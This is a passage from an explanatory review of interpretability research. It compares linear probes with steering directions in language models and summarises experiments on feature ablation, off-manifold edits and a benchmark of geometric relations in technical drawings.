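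The edited states may also be unlike any the model normally produces. In the example, (0, 0) lies between the two groups, where there were no passages. A drop in accuracy could then be a reaction to an unfamiliar state. Random edits of the same size control for how far the state moves, but they may not make it equally unfamiliar. *MANCE* (Avitan and Goldberg, 2026) estimates where natural embeddings lie and restricts edits to that region. It reports better non-linear erasure in tests covering 119 settings, which supports the idea that leaving the region does avoidable damage.

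### Reading and steering

A researcher can also try to steer the model by adding a vector to its hidden states. The probe's weights are often a poor choice for this vector. In the noisy example, the best probe has weights proportional to (4, 1), but moving a state from one class to the other requires a step along (1, 1), the direction of the difference between the class means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared a range of directions between these two types, adjusting the strength so that each had the same effect on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was.

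*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar gap when steering Llama 3.1 8B between conflicting instructions, such as whether to use the past or present tense. The direction that best separated the cases scored 0.156 on the paper's measure of successful steering, while the average of several probes scored 0.530. So the model may still use a property even if steering with a probe's weights fails.

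In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) rewrote Gemma 2 2B's computations as sums of sparse features and traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which to the model's next word. When they removed the features that contributed only to a toxicity probe, its average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next word stayed the same in every prompt. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word in every prompt but barely changed the toxicity score.

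The experiment partly built in this separation by selecting features that contributed to one result and not the other. Recognising toxicity might also affect what the model writes several words later. For truthfulness, removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of prompts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise finds that the features most aligned with a truth probe are not necessarily those that affect behaviour. When features were chosen partly by how active they were, the model's behaviour changed nearly three times as often.

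### Four tests on geometric constraints

*Decodable but Not Actionable* tested reading, answering, influence and steering separately, using technical drawings described as text. The task was to identify the relation between two shapes, such as parallel, tangent or none, from eight options. The probes and the models answered the same questions, and the scores for reading and answering are macro F1, for which guessing gives about 0.125:

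| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe reads the relation | 8 | 0.683 to 0.725 |
| The model chooses the relation itself | 8 | 0.028 to 0.344 |
| Restoring a shape's original hidden state at layer 4, after adding noise to its input, restores the probe's prediction | 3 | 75% to 84% of cases |
| Adding a difference of means changes the model's answer to "parallel" | 3 | 0% to 7% of cases (random directions: 0.5% to 8.2%) |

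The gap between the first two rows is the clearest evidence that these models fail to use relations that a probe can read. Part of the gap arises because the models favor certain answers. Mistral 7B, for example, answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for this raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, still far below the probes' scores.

The restoration test is weaker evidence about whether the model uses what the probe reads, because it measures the probe's prediction rather than the model's answer. It shows that the shape's hidden state influences what the probe later reads. The steering test covered only the change from "no constraint" to "parallel" for this task, so other directions or relations might work better.

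Fine-tuning three of the models on 400 labelled pairs raised their own scores from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Classifiers trained on the same number of pairs, but given only the numbers in the drawings, reached at most 0.484, so starting from the pretrained models helped. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use relations they already encoded, but it could also have changed the hidden states themselves. Applying the original probes to the fine-tuned models' hidden states would help distinguish these explanations.
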